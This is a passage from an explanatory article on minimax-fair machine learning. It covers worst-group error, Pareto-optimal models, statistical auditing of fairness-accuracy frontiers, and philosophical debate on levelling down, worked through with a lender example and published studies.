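With minimax training, the lowest accuracy for any diagnosis was 63.9%. The model recognised about two-thirds of melanomas, up from fewer than half, but it misclassified more than a third of ordinary moles. Weighting each diagnosis by its share of the images gives an overall accuracy of about 65%, slightly below the 67% from calling every lesion a mole. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful missed melanomas and unnecessary biopsies are. The minimax rule includes neither harm, so mistaking a melanoma for a mole counts as no worse than the reverse.

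When the groups are the outcomes, the designer doesn't need to retrain at all. Martinez and colleagues show that every Pareto optimal predictor can be obtained from an ordinary one by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its group weight, dividing by how common the outcome is, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose an ordinary model gives a lesion a 20% chance of being melanoma and an 80% chance of being a mole. With equal weights, the adjusted chance of melanoma is

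(0.20 ÷ 0.111) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.111 + 0.80 ÷ 0.67) = 60%

The model diagnoses melanoma more readily, much as a doctor might lower the threshold for ordering a biopsy, but it has learned nothing new about skin. Much of the gain on the intensive-care data probably came from a similar shift, since most of the low-accuracy groups there consisted of patients who died.

#### Income and credit

Minimax training made little difference when the groups were purely demographic. On the Adult dataset of census incomes, switching a linear model from average-error to minimax training raised men's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.0% and slightly lowered women's, from 92.3% to 91.9%. Results varied by about 0.3 to 0.4 points between random splits of the data. A neural network with minimax training reached 81.3% for men, but comparing that with the linear model's 80.5% overstates the effect of minimax training because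 the type of model also changed.

Men make up 68% of that dataset, so training to minimize average error already gives most of the weight to the group with the higher error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag's noise estimates also suggest that men's incomes are harder to predict from the recorded features, whatever the training method.

Dividing the same people by both sex and ethnicity gave a similar result, with worst-group accuracy of 80.6% under average-error training and 80.9% under minimax training with a neural network. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, minimax training raised women's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.5% and men's from 71.2% to 71.6%. But the figures for women varied by more than five points between splits, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

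#### Crime rates

Diana and colleagues tested MinimaxFair with linear regression, where the convergence guarantee fully applies. They predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by each community's largest racial group. A model trained to minimize average error had its highest mean squared error in communities where Black residents were the largest group and its lowest, 0.005, in those where white residents were. MinimaxFair lowered the highest error to slightly under 0.02. Three groups then had nearly equal errors, and the error for white communities rose to a little below theirs.

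The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper gives the starting error for Black communities as 0.3, which would mean the error fell more than fifteenfold. But crime rates in this dataset are scaled from 0 to 1, so a mean squared error of 0.3 would mean predictions were typically off by about 0.55. That is implausibly large for a regression with 133 features tested on its training data. The figure may be a misprint for 0.03, in which case the error fell by about a third.

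The near-equal errors are typical. When a designer can mix models, lowering the highest group error usually raises another group's, until at least two groups share the highest error. The lender's case is an exception because group B has the higher error rate even under its own best model.

### Later tests on demographic groups

In larger tests, minimax training seldom helped when groups were defined by age, sex or race alone. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used hospital records, including one database of 212,140 patients, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They compared average-error training with separate models for each group, balanced training, several forms of distributionally robust optimisation, and choosing among trained models by their worst-group results.

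With few exceptions, no method did better than training on all the data to minimize average error. Balanced training, for example, made predicted death rates more accurate for Black patients but did not generally improve the other measures.

The study also predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-III, the database behind the 53.6-point gain. On this task, training to minimize average error gave the best results overall, in the worst-served group and in every group examined. The two results are compatible because the studies used different groups and measures. Martinez and colleagues included the outcome in their group definitions and reported accuracy, which depends on how readily the model predicts death. Pfohl and colleagues used only demographic groups, and one of their main measures was how well a model ranks patients by risk, which does not change when the model predicts death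 more readily.

Robust training sometimes worsened performance, especially for younger patients when the groups were defined by age. One likely reason is the difference in death rates, which were 0.7% among the youngest adults and 4.1% among the oldest. Deaths are harder to predict when the rate is closer to 50%, so the oldest patients tend to have the highest loss under any model. Minimizing only the highest loss therefore focuses training on them, even if their loss can't be reduced much further. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting the loss for each group's death rate, which reduced the harm but did not consistently improve performance. They concluded that helping a particular group may require more data or less noisy data.

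#### When average-error training is already minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, explain why the two kinds of training often give the same result. They prove that average-error training gives every group its lowest possible risk on the training data if two conditions hold:

- The features reveal which group each person belongs to.
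- The model class is flexible enough to combine any two of its models, using one for some people and the other for the rest.

Suppose average-error training produced a model with a higher risk on group B than B's own best model. The designer could use B's best model for group B and leave the predictions for group A unchanged. The combined model would be in the class and have a lower average error, so average-error training would have produced it instead.

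The lender's five-model class fails the second condition. If it contained a model that used M1 for group A and M3 for group B, that model would have error rates of 10% and 20%, and both kinds of training would select it. The theorem describes cases where the utopia point is the only point on the front, so there is no trade-off between the groups' error rates.

The first condition can hold in part. If the features identify 70% of a group's members with certainty, and the class contains the rule that identifies them, average-error training matches the group's best model for at least those 70%. The two kinds of training also coincide if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known and if average-error training finds the best possible predictor.

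Singh and colleagues then compared average-error training with MinimaxFair on 36 datasets, with group membership included as a feature. They tested five kinds of model, from logistic regression to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For all five, they could rule out that worst-group accuracy on new data was, on average, a percentage point or more lower with average-error training than with MinimaxFair.

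The results were less clear for cross-entropy. On new data, the researchers could not rule out a disadvantage of 0.01 for logistic regression or for decision trees of limited depth. This fits the theory, because less flexible models are less able to perform well for several groups at once. Some neural networks trained with MinimaxFair were much less accurate for the worst-served group than ordinary ones, possibly because the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge for neural networks.

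These results are averages across datasets, so minimax training may still have helped in a few. The 36 datasets are also less varied than they might seem, since 24 came from one US census survey, covering three prediction tasks in four states with two ways of grouping people. Even so, the study is a good reason to try average-error training with a flexible model first. That takes one training run, while Singh and colleagues allowed MinimaxFair up to 10,000 rounds, or 200 for neural networks.

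### Where minimax training still helps

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports clear gains on a different kind of problem. Models trained to minimise average error had moderate average accuracy but were almost always wrong for some minority groups. Robust training without group labels was sometimes even worse. Group distributionally robust optimisation partly solved the problem. The paper's proposed method, which also allows for uncertainty about the people within each group, did better still, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

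*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise notes that group distributionally robust optimisation reportedly improves worst-group performance considerably on biased image datasets, such as the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds described earlier. It adds that the method is harder to use in practice because it needs a group label for every training or validation example. Someone often has to add those labels by hand, or use software to find the misleading pattern first.

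Demographic groups in hospital or census data rarely break the majority's pattern as completely as waterbirds photographed against land do. Minimax training therefore seems most useful when a rare group breaks a pattern that holds for almost all other cases, or when the groups include a rare outcome that an ordinary model seldom predicts.

In a 2026 study, Tanji and colleagues predicted employment from US census samples for every available state and year, trying every possible way of dividing people into groups. Minimax training and their own method, BADR, consistently produced smaller gaps between groups than sampling people uniformly or training on one group alone. Their six measures included differences in selection rates and in true positive rates. A model can narrow such gaps by performing worse for the better-off group, so these results do not establish that minimax training lowered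 the error of the worst-served group.

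## Judging from limited data whether a model is on the front

So far, we have assumed that the lender knows each model's error rates exactly. In practice, it must estimate them from past applicants whose outcomes it knows, and chance can easily hide or reverse a difference of a few points.

### Sampling error in group risks

Suppose the lender tests its models on 500 past applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. If a model's true error rate in a group is r, and the test sample contains n members of that group, the standard error of the estimated rate is

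√(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

M3's standard error in group B is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 points. About 95% of samples would give an estimate within 8 points of the true 20%, or between 12% and 28%. M2's true rate of 24% is well inside that range. In group A, M3's standard error is only 1.9 points.

Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, because people on whom the models agree don't affect the difference between them. If M2 and M3 disagree about 10% of group B, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points with one shared sample of 100, compared with 5.9 with a separate sample of 100 for each model. Even with the shared sample, M2 would look at least as good as M3 for group B more than one time in ten. The lender would need about 250 members of group B to make the four-point difference between M2 and M3 twice its standard error. With the same rate of disagreement,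 it would need about 1,000 for the two-point difference between M2 and M5.

### The smallest group and the highest estimate

These calculations apply to models that the lender chose before seeing the test data. Training picks a model because it fits the sample well, so its error on the training data is usually too low. Diana and colleagues deal with this by proving a bound that covers every model in the class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between a model's sample error and its true error in group g is at most a constant times

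√((ln(1/δ) + d × ln n_g) ÷ n_g)

Here n_g is the number of group members in the sample, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the model class is by the largest number of data points its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is one more than the number of features. The formula shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it can't be used to calculate a margin because the paper does not give the constant.

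The smallest group has the largest such term, so it determines the corresponding bound for the minimax value. Doubling the records from group A would not tighten this bound, and neither would giving group B more weight in training, because the bound depends on the number of people in each group, not on the weights.

The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of four groups, and the lender tests it on 100 people from each. The highest of the four estimates will average about 24%, so one group will look badly served just because of chance in sampling. With ten groups, the highest will average about 26%.

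Choosing between models creates a bias in the opposite direction, because the model with the lowest estimated worst-group error has probably benefited from sampling error. The lender can avoid both biases by using one part of the data to choose a model and identify its worst-served group, and another part to measure that group's risk. The new estimate is unbiased for that group, but if the lender identified the wrong group, the true worst-group risk is higher.

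### How limited data shifts the trade-off

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* examines what happens when a designer aims for a particular point on the frontier but has to estimate the model from a sample. In its main setting, outcomes in each of two groups follow a different linear rule plus random noise, and a single linear model is used for both groups. The designer chooses a weight for each group and tries to minimise the weighted sum of squared errors.

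A small estimation error can noticeably change each group's risk while barely changing the weighted sum of those risks. Suppose there is one feature, with an average squared value of 1 in both groups. The best slope is 2 for group A and 0 for group B. With equal weights, the best shared slope is 1, which makes each group's risk 1 higher than under its own best model. If the sample gives a slope of 1.1 instead, this excess falls to 0.81 for group A and rises to 1.21 for group B, but the average excess rises only from 1 to 1.01.

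After weighting, a small change from the best shared slope helps one group about as much as it hurts the other, so the effects cancel in the weighted sum but not within each group. With plenty of data, and under some conditions on the features, each group has close to an even chance of doing better than the designer intended. The two groups can't both do better at once, because the weighted sum can't fall below its minimum.

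Limited data harms a group more, on average, when its features vary more widely. In simulations with 15 features and 30 people per group, one group's features were 2.5 times as spread out as the other's, and its risk rose more on average. When the features were equally spread out in both groups, samples of 50 and 30 people led to roughly equal increases in risk. Equal sample sizes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for limited data to raise both groups' risks equally.

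#### Group weights and sample shares

A group's weight represents how much the designer cares about its errors. Average-error training sets this weight to the group's share of the sample, which also determines how much the designer knows about the group. A lender that collects extra records from group B therefore also gives that group more weight, unless it corrects for this in training.

Suppose the designer can afford a fixed number of outcome records and already knows how the features are distributed in each group. A lender might be in this position if it has every applicant's file but few repayment records. In the simplest case, where each group's features are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the split that minimises the paper's bound on the expected loss is

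n_A ÷ n_B = (w_A × σ_A × s_A) ÷ (w_B × σ_B × s_B)

where w is the group's weight, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in its outcomes, and s is the spread of its features. If the groups have equal weights and equally spread features, but group B's outcomes are twice as noisy, two-thirds of the records should come from group B.

A designer who also has to estimate how the features are distributed faces a second source of error. The best shared model is a compromise between the two groups' own best models, and the right compromise depends on how each group's features vary. Errors in estimating that variation matter more when the groups' best models are further apart, and sampling the groups equally reduces these errors most. The best split of the sample therefore moves towards half and half as the groups' best models move further apart, even if the designer cares more about one group.

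A further bound in the paper covers all weights at once, so the designer can look at the whole estimated frontier before choosing among them. The largest gap between the intended and actual group risks shrinks roughly as 1/√n_A + 1/√n_B, so too little data from either group limits how accurately the designer can map the frontier.

### Testing whether a model can be improved

An auditor usually starts with a model already in use and wants to know whether a better one exists. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* relies on the link between the Pareto front and weighted sums of the group errors. This link holds here because the achievable pairs of group errors form a convex set when decisions can be random. If no choice of weights makes a model's weighted sum the lowest achievable, some other model has lower error for both groups.

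M5 does not have the lowest weighted average error for any choice of group weights. Its gap from the lowest available error is smallest, at 2.4 points, when group A's weight is 4/9 and group B's is 5/9. This is also the most by which a mixed model can lower both groups' error rates at once. Applying M2 to eight applicants in nine and M3 to the ninth gives error rates of 12.6% and 23.6%, each 2.4 points below M5's.

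With real data, the auditor must estimate the lowest weighted sums. The method estimates the expected loss from each decision for people with given features, selects the better decision for each choice of weights, and averages the results. It also describes how sampling error affects all these sums together, so the auditor can test whether a deployed model is on the frontier. The paper's definition of the frontier also treats a smaller gap between groups as an improvement. The auditor can also test whether leaving out a particular feature is optimal, and estimate how far the model is from the frontier's most equal point.

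The comparison is with every possible rule that uses the recorded features. A lender restricted to simple models might fail the test even though no model it could use would do better. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, allow the auditor to restrict the alternatives, for example to linear models or to rules that accept a limited number of people. Their test works as follows:

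1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate model, by almost any method.
3. Use the second part to test whether the candidate is more accurate than the deployed model for each group and has a smaller gap between groups.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and take the median p-value.

The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the candidate were not really an improvement. Each split has one p-value per criterion, and the auditor uses the largest, so the candidate has to pass on every criterion. If the median of these largest p-values across splits is below 2.5%, the auditor concludes that the model can be improved. This threshold keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% or below.

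Using many splits also makes cheating harder. An auditor who wanted a positive result could keep splitting the data until one split gave a p-value below 5%. If the p-values were independent, the auditor would succeed within 20 attempts 64% of the time, even when no improvement existed. Auerbach and colleagues prove that using the median of enough splits is more robust to this manipulation. With independent p-values, seven splits would be enough.

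An auditor can change the criteria. One interested only in group risks would drop the requirement for a smaller gap, which M2 fails when compared with M5. The auditor can also choose the size of each gain or loss to test for. For example, no sample can prove that group A could do better without harming group B at all, because that would require showing that group B's loss is exactly zero. The auditor could instead test whether group A would gain while group B's accuracy fell by less than 1% of its current level.

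Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital's software that gave patients a risk score and automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile in a care-management programme. They rejected the hypothesis that no linear classifier could improve both accuracy and fairness. They found that the hospital could make the programme much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without losing fairness.

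### When outcomes are missing for some people

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans, and a court can observe misconduct before trial only among defendants it releases. This is called the selective labels problem. Error rates calculated from the observed cases can be misleading because the unobserved cases may differ.

Suppose the lender has repayment records for 150 of the 200 applicants in group B and refused the other 50. Among the 150, M5 makes 40 errors and M2 makes 34. M5 could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of the other 50, so its error rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. The range for M2 is 17% to 42%.

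The ranges overlap, but the lender may still be able to tell which model is better. Suppose M2 and M5 disagree about only four of the 50 refused applicants. The models are either both right or both wrong about each of the other 46, whatever those applicants would have done. Even if M5 is right about all four, M2 makes two fewer errors in total. If they disagreed about ten, M5 might be the better model.

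Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this reasoning into a general method for yes-or-no outcomes. They measure accuracy by error rates and fairness by the gap in selection rates. Only the error rates depend on the missing outcomes. They fill in each missing outcome with the deployed model's prediction, the assumption that makes it hardest for another rule to do better. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups without a larger gap, it is better for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement for whichever group gains less.

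If no rule passes, the deployed model would be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes, but it may be off the frontier under the true ones.

The method needs some observed outcomes, including both repayments and defaults, for essentially every combination of features. A lender that automatically refused everyone below an income cut-off could not meet this condition. The bounds also assume that the distribution of the observed data is known, and Liu and colleagues are still developing a way to allow for sampling error.

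Such a test already exists under the stronger assumption that the recorded features fully explain any link between getting a loan and repaying it. The lender can then give more weight to the outcomes of people who got loans despite being unlikely to. If only a quarter of applicants with a certain profile received a loan, each recipient's outcome counts four times. But the assumption fails if loan officers also relied on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview. If their impressions were accurate, the applicants they refused would have defaulted more often than accepted applicants with the same recorded features, and reweighting the accepted applicants would not reveal this.

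### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can produce strong evidence that a better model exists, at least for a particular population, loss, list of groups and class of models. Such evidence has legal significance in the United States, where employment law prohibits a selection procedure with a disparate impact if another procedure would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less disparate impact. But these cases usually concern selection rates, so a model with lower error rates in every group would not necessarily count as less discriminatory. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) presents a method for proving that an alternative exists when the challenger has few resources and little information.

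Certifying that a model is on the front is much harder. The test may find no improvement because none exists, because the search in step 2 missed one, or because the sample was too small. If the auditor had only 100 members of group B to test M5 against M2, the result would probably not be statistically significant, even though M2 dominates M5. A confidence set for the front has the same limitation, since it may include models that are slightly off the front.

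If a challenger tries enough models on the same data, some will look better on that data by chance, so searching harder does not settle whether a model is on the front. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) found in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that formal definitions of a less discriminatory algorithm face fundamental difficulties without held-out data on which to compare models.

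A firm can, however, certify that retraining the same type of model with new random seeds is unlikely to be worthwhile. Each retraining can give similar accuracy but a different gap between groups. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, give a rule for when to stop. The firm states the cost of training another model and the value of reducing the gap. If another model costs $1,000 and a one-point reduction is worth $100,000, the firm should stop once the next model's expected improvement is below a hundredth of a point. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on that improvement, a limit that holds with high probability even though the firm checks it after every model.

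In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the expected gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. The method also works for other average losses, so a designer could use it with a weighted sum of group risks. But the certificate covers only the training procedure the firm repeated, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from better features, more data or a different type of model.

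## Equal error rates and the levelling-down objection

If the lender replaces M3 with M4 to equalise error rates across the groups, it makes 24 more errors in group A, and group B gains nothing. This is levelling down, because the gap closes only by making the better-served group worse off.

### No equal-risk model beats minimax

A model with equal group risks is never better for any group than the minimax model from the same class. Suppose a model h has risk r in every group, and let m be the lowest worst-group risk that any model in the class achieves. Since h has worst-group risk r, m is at most r. The minimax model's risk is at most m in every group, and therefore at most r.

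If a group's risk under the minimax model is below r, requiring equality makes that group worse off and no group better off. Diana and colleagues point out that a designer could find the best equal-risk model by training the minimax model and then adding errors for every group whose risk is below the maximum. For example, the lender could take M3 and reverse its prediction for a randomly chosen one in 22 applicants from group A. Group A's error rate would rise from 17% to 20%, and both groups would have the same rates as under M4.

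The proof assumes that the designer equalises the same loss that the minimax rule uses. For instance, a model with equal true positive rates could still have a lower error rate for some group than the minimax model.

A parity rule can also allow a small gap of d points between group risks. A model that satisfies this rule can improve on the minimax model by at most d points for any group, because its highest group risk is at least m and its lowest is therefore at least m − d. With a tolerance of three points, the lender could use M3.

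### Bicycle hire and reoffending

Diana and colleagues compared MinimaxFair with an existing algorithm for equalising error rates. They used linear regression to predict demand from 8,760 hours of bicycle-hire records from Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. The two models differed only in that equalising the error rates raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value, without reducing those for spring or summer.

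Equalizing error rates raised them more on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex. Group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% under the minimax model, but were all between 38% and 39% under the equal-error model. Even the group with the highest error rate under minimax had a rate about six percentage points higher under the equal-error model.

Equalising the error rates did not require such a large loss, because randomly reversing some of the minimax model's predictions in the better-served groups would have equalised them at about 32.5%. The further six points probably came from the type of classifier and the training method, which could not make such targeted changes. Both comparisons measured errors on the training data, so they show how well each algorithm solved its own problem, not how accurate the models would be for new people.

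Training for equality is harder than minimax training, which never needs negative weights. To raise the error of a group whose error is too low, an equality algorithm may have to give that group a negative weight, which rewards mistakes about its members. Squared error is then no longer convex, so standard methods can't guarantee the best model. In the bicycle comparison, the equality algorithm's weights happened to stay positive. For COMPAS, Diana and colleagues had to use a classifier that can handle negative weights, and they used it for both algorithms to keep the comparison fair.

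They think levelling down is especially hard to defend when most of the people affected are disadvantaged, as when an agency predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Raising the error rate for some of these children does not transfer anything from the rich to the poor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases where fairness constraints make some subgroups significantly worse off.

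### Image classifiers that get worse for everyone

In image recognition, fairness methods often lower accuracy for every group, including the one they are supposed to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap narrowed, but accuracy fell both overall and for the worse-served group.

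The explanation lies in how well large neural networks fit their training data. They can classify almost every training image correctly, so every group's training error is already close to zero, and a penalty that compares the groups on those images has almost nothing to correct. Of the three parts of expected error, noise and bias are both negligible here. Image datasets usually record only one label per picture, so the data contain no disagreement to count as noise. The gap on new images therefore comes almost entirely from variance, the error due to learning from a limited sample:

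gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

A penalty can still narrow this gap by making training less effective for everyone. A classifier that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group, so anything that moves a good classifier towards guessing tends to reduce the gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods do this by accident, for example by adding noise or unsuitable synthetic images to training.

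Their remedy is to give the worst-served group more varied training data. They use held-out images to identify that group, then generate new images for it with a neural network. This was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. They also recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group, because reporting only overall accuracy and the gap between groups can hide a decline in every group.

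The argument applies only to models that can fit their training data almost perfectly. On noisier records, such as loan histories, training error usually stays well above zero, and a penalty can shift errors from one group to another.

### When a penalty pushes the lender off the front

Suppose the lender chooses the model with the lowest value of

average error + k × (gap between the groups' error rates)

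where k is the increase in average error that the lender would accept to narrow the gap by one point.

| k | Model chosen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | M1 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.36 | M2 |
| Between 0.36 and 0.8 | M3 |
| Above 0.8 | M4 |

As long as group B has the higher error rate, the same objective can be written as

(0.8 − k) × R_A + (0.2 + k) × R_B

When k is below 0.8, both weights are positive, so the penalty is another way of setting group weights, and the chosen model is on the Pareto front. Above 0.8, group A's weight is negative, so the lender rewards errors in group A and therefore prefers M4 to M3.

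A fixed limit on the gap can be worse than a penalty. If the lender picks the single model with the fewest total errors among those with a gap of at most 11 points, it picks M5, which makes 172 errors compared with M3's 176. M2 is better for both groups, but its gap of 12 points exceeds the limit.

Many fairness penalties measure something other than a gap in group risks. The one that Tanji and colleagues found to push employment models off the Pareto front was a measure of individual fairness, broadly the idea that similar people should get similar predictions. Their alternative, BADR (short for Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarization), lets the designer choose a fairness measure but restricts the choice to models on the front. It solves one problem inside another:

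1. For a given set of group weights, train the model with the lowest weighted sum of group losses.
2. Adjust the weights to improve the chosen fairness measure, and repeat.

The method cannot reward errors, because the fairness measure affects only the weights and the weights can't be negative. A weight may depend on a person's group but not also on their outcome, since the objective would then no longer be a weighted sum of group losses. BADR updates the model and the weights together in small steps to save time, instead of retraining from scratch for each new set of weights.

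If the lender measures fairness by the gap in error rates, BADR searches for M3, which has the smallest gap on the front. With two groups and no jumps in the front, the model with the smallest gap is always a minimax choice too. BADR is therefore most useful when there are more than two groups or the designer cares about another measure, such as selection rates. Tanji and colleagues tested seven measures and found that BADR improved the chosen one compared with minimax and balanced training, without reducing accuracy on new data. Their convergence proof covers strongly convex losses and guarantees only that the search approaches weights that no small adjustment would improve, so a better point might exist elsewhere on the front.

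### Parfit's objection

Philosophers had debated levelling down long before anyone applied it to predictive models. The objection got its name from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in a 1991 lecture published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Its target is the view that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any effects such as envy or domination. Parfit calls this telic egalitarianism. His argument runs as follows:

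1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes the outcome better in at least one respect, whatever the method.
2. One method is to make the better-off people worse off without helping anyone else.
3. An outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody is not better in any respect.
4. Therefore, inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit imagined a world in which some people are blind and others can see. A telic egalitarian who objects to natural inequalities has to accept that blinding everyone would be better in one way, even though it would do nothing for people who are already blind. By contrast, Parfit was inclined to think that, in a suitably simplified case, taking one eye from each sighted person and giving it to a blind person would be justified, because it would greatly benefit the blind.

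Almost everyone agrees that levelling down would be wrong overall. The dispute is about whether it is good in any respect. In the lender's case, the question is whether closing the three-point gap between M3's error rates counts at all in M4's favour.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell brought the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, because most of its methods define fairness as a smaller gap between groups. In one of their examples, a system that finds fewer cancers in one group can satisfy a parity criterion by missing more in the other.

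An alternative to requiring equal error rates is to set a minimum detection rate for every group. Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in the other. A hospital could make the rates equal by lowering the first to 70%. If it instead has to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, lowering the first group's rate doesn't help, and the hospital has to find more cancers in the second group.

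A minimum rate is not enough by itself, because the hospital could meet it by telling every patient that they have cancer. It also needs a limit on false alarms. Several models may meet the minimum rate. Choosing the one with the fewest total errors is the same as using the relaxed version of MinimaxFair, except that the ceiling on group error comes from a judgement about acceptable harm. If no available model meets the standard, the designer must improve the system, lower the standard or decide not to use a model.

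### Kaplow and Shavell on fairness and Pareto

Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, object to a much wider range of fairness principles. Their target is any principle that depends at least partly on something other than people's well-being, such as whether the person who caused an injury was at fault. They argue that anyone who gives weight to such a principle will sometimes favour a legal rule that makes every person worse off.

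Suppose rule X is fairer than rule Y in this sense. If everyone is worse off under X, the conflict already exists. If everyone is better off under X, imagine that its administrative costs rise until everyone is slightly worse off under it than under Y. X is still fairer, so someone who cares about fairness will still prefer it if the loss is small enough. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, everyone's well-being is 88 under the fairer rule and 90 under the other, but an analyst who values the fairness at 5 units still prefers the fairer rule.

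The same reasoning applies to models if group risks replace well-being. Suppose two models have identical group risks, but only one has equal selection rates. If that model's risk rises slightly enough in both groups, a designer who gives any weight to equal selection rates will still prefer it, even though it is now worse for both groups.

However, the argument does not cover every concern about gaps. Kaplow and Shavell exempt concerns about the distribution of income that depend only on people's well-being. The gap in error rates similarly depends only on the group risks. As the penalty calculation showed, the lender can give that gap some weight without choosing a dominated model, as long as k stays below 0.8. The conflict arises only if the lender gives the gap so much weight that it counts errors in group A as a benefit.

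Kaplow and Shavell also concentrate on cases where everyone starts in the same position, such as drivers who are equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, so everyone prefers the same rule. The lender's applicants, however, already belong to group A or group B, so they may disagree about which model is best. Even proof that fairness conflicts with a unanimous preference does not settle which should take priority. Kaplow and Shavell expect most people to be troubled by overriding a unanimous preference, but someone who thinks that fairness matters for its own sake could accept doing so.

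### Equality as one value among several

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) accepts that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. He understands equality as comparative fairness, according to which it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He also thinks any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, who values equality alongside other things, such as how well people's lives go. A pluralist can say that blinding everyone would be fairer in one respect but still terrible.

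Temkin attributes much of the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. He argues that most people reject this principle once they consider other values. Suppose vicious sinners fare better than saints. Many people think this is worse, in at least one respect, than a world where the sinners get what they deserve, even if the saints are equally well off in both. If justice can matter even when it benefits nobody, perhaps equality can too.

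Parfit did not think that pluralism answered the objection. He later argued (Parfit 2012) that we should reject a moral theory if it makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, adds that the objection still severely limits the weight a pluralist can give to equality if inequality is measured by adding up individual complaints about being worse off. Suppose one person is better off than 999 others, and each complaint is the distance from the best-off person. Taking one unit from that person reduces the total complaint by 999 units. To avoid approving of this overall, a pluralist has to give a unit of complaint less than 1/999 of the weight of a unit of well-being.

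For the lender, the corresponding limit is 0.8, which leaves a wide margin. A pluralist could regret M3's three-point gap and still choose M3, unless closing the gap mattered more to them than avoiding 24 extra errors in group A. Pluralists also have to consider how the groups fare in other respects. If group A is the poorer group, adding errors about its members could increase overall inequality while equalizing error rates.

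### Parity as a duty about treatment

Other egalitarians hold that we should sometimes aim for equality because we owe it to people, not because inequality makes an outcome worse. Parfit calls this deontic egalitarianism and notes that it can avoid the levelling-down objection completely. Its supporters need not think inequality is bad in itself, so they need not welcome its removal by levelling down. On this reading, a parity criterion describes a duty to treat groups alike, and a lender that violates this duty has wronged group B.

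It is less clear that such a duty would favour M4 over M3. In one version that Parfit describes, people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. Group B would then have a claim to a better model, but M4 does not give it one. In another version, equal treatment is the default whenever we have no reason to treat people differently, because unequal treatment suggests favouritism. But the lender has a reason to use M3, which prevents 24 errors in group A without making group B worse off. To support M4, the duty would have to require equal treatment even when it helps nobody.

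The philosopher Sune Holm offered one account of such a duty in 2022. He argued that parity criteria apply a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome, which concerns how to satisfy people's competing claims to a good, which here might be an accurate prediction. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle would in this context require equal chances for individuals, whereas parity criteria compare groups. Equal error rates for two groups do not give each applicant an equal chance of an accurate prediction. M4 has an error rate of 20% in both groups, but in the earlier example it was wrong for 12% of the younger members of group A and 28% of the older ones.

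### Equal burdens as pressure to improve

Equality may also have useful effects. If a lender's errors fall mainly on a minority, the majority has little reason to complain. Under M4, group A would share the burden, and its 800 applicants might have more influence over the lender than group B's 200. The lender would also lose more money on bad decisions, and so have more reason to pay for better data. The levelling-down objection does not apply to this argument, since the aim is to help group B eventually.

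This would work only if group A noticed the errors and blamed the model, and if a better model were possible. If group B's outcomes are hard to predict for reasons the lender can't change, the extra errors would continue indefinitely. A regulator could also create pressure without the extra errors, for instance by making the lender publish M3's error rates or by setting a minimum standard that M3 doesn't meet.

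### A frontier that counts a smaller gap as a gain

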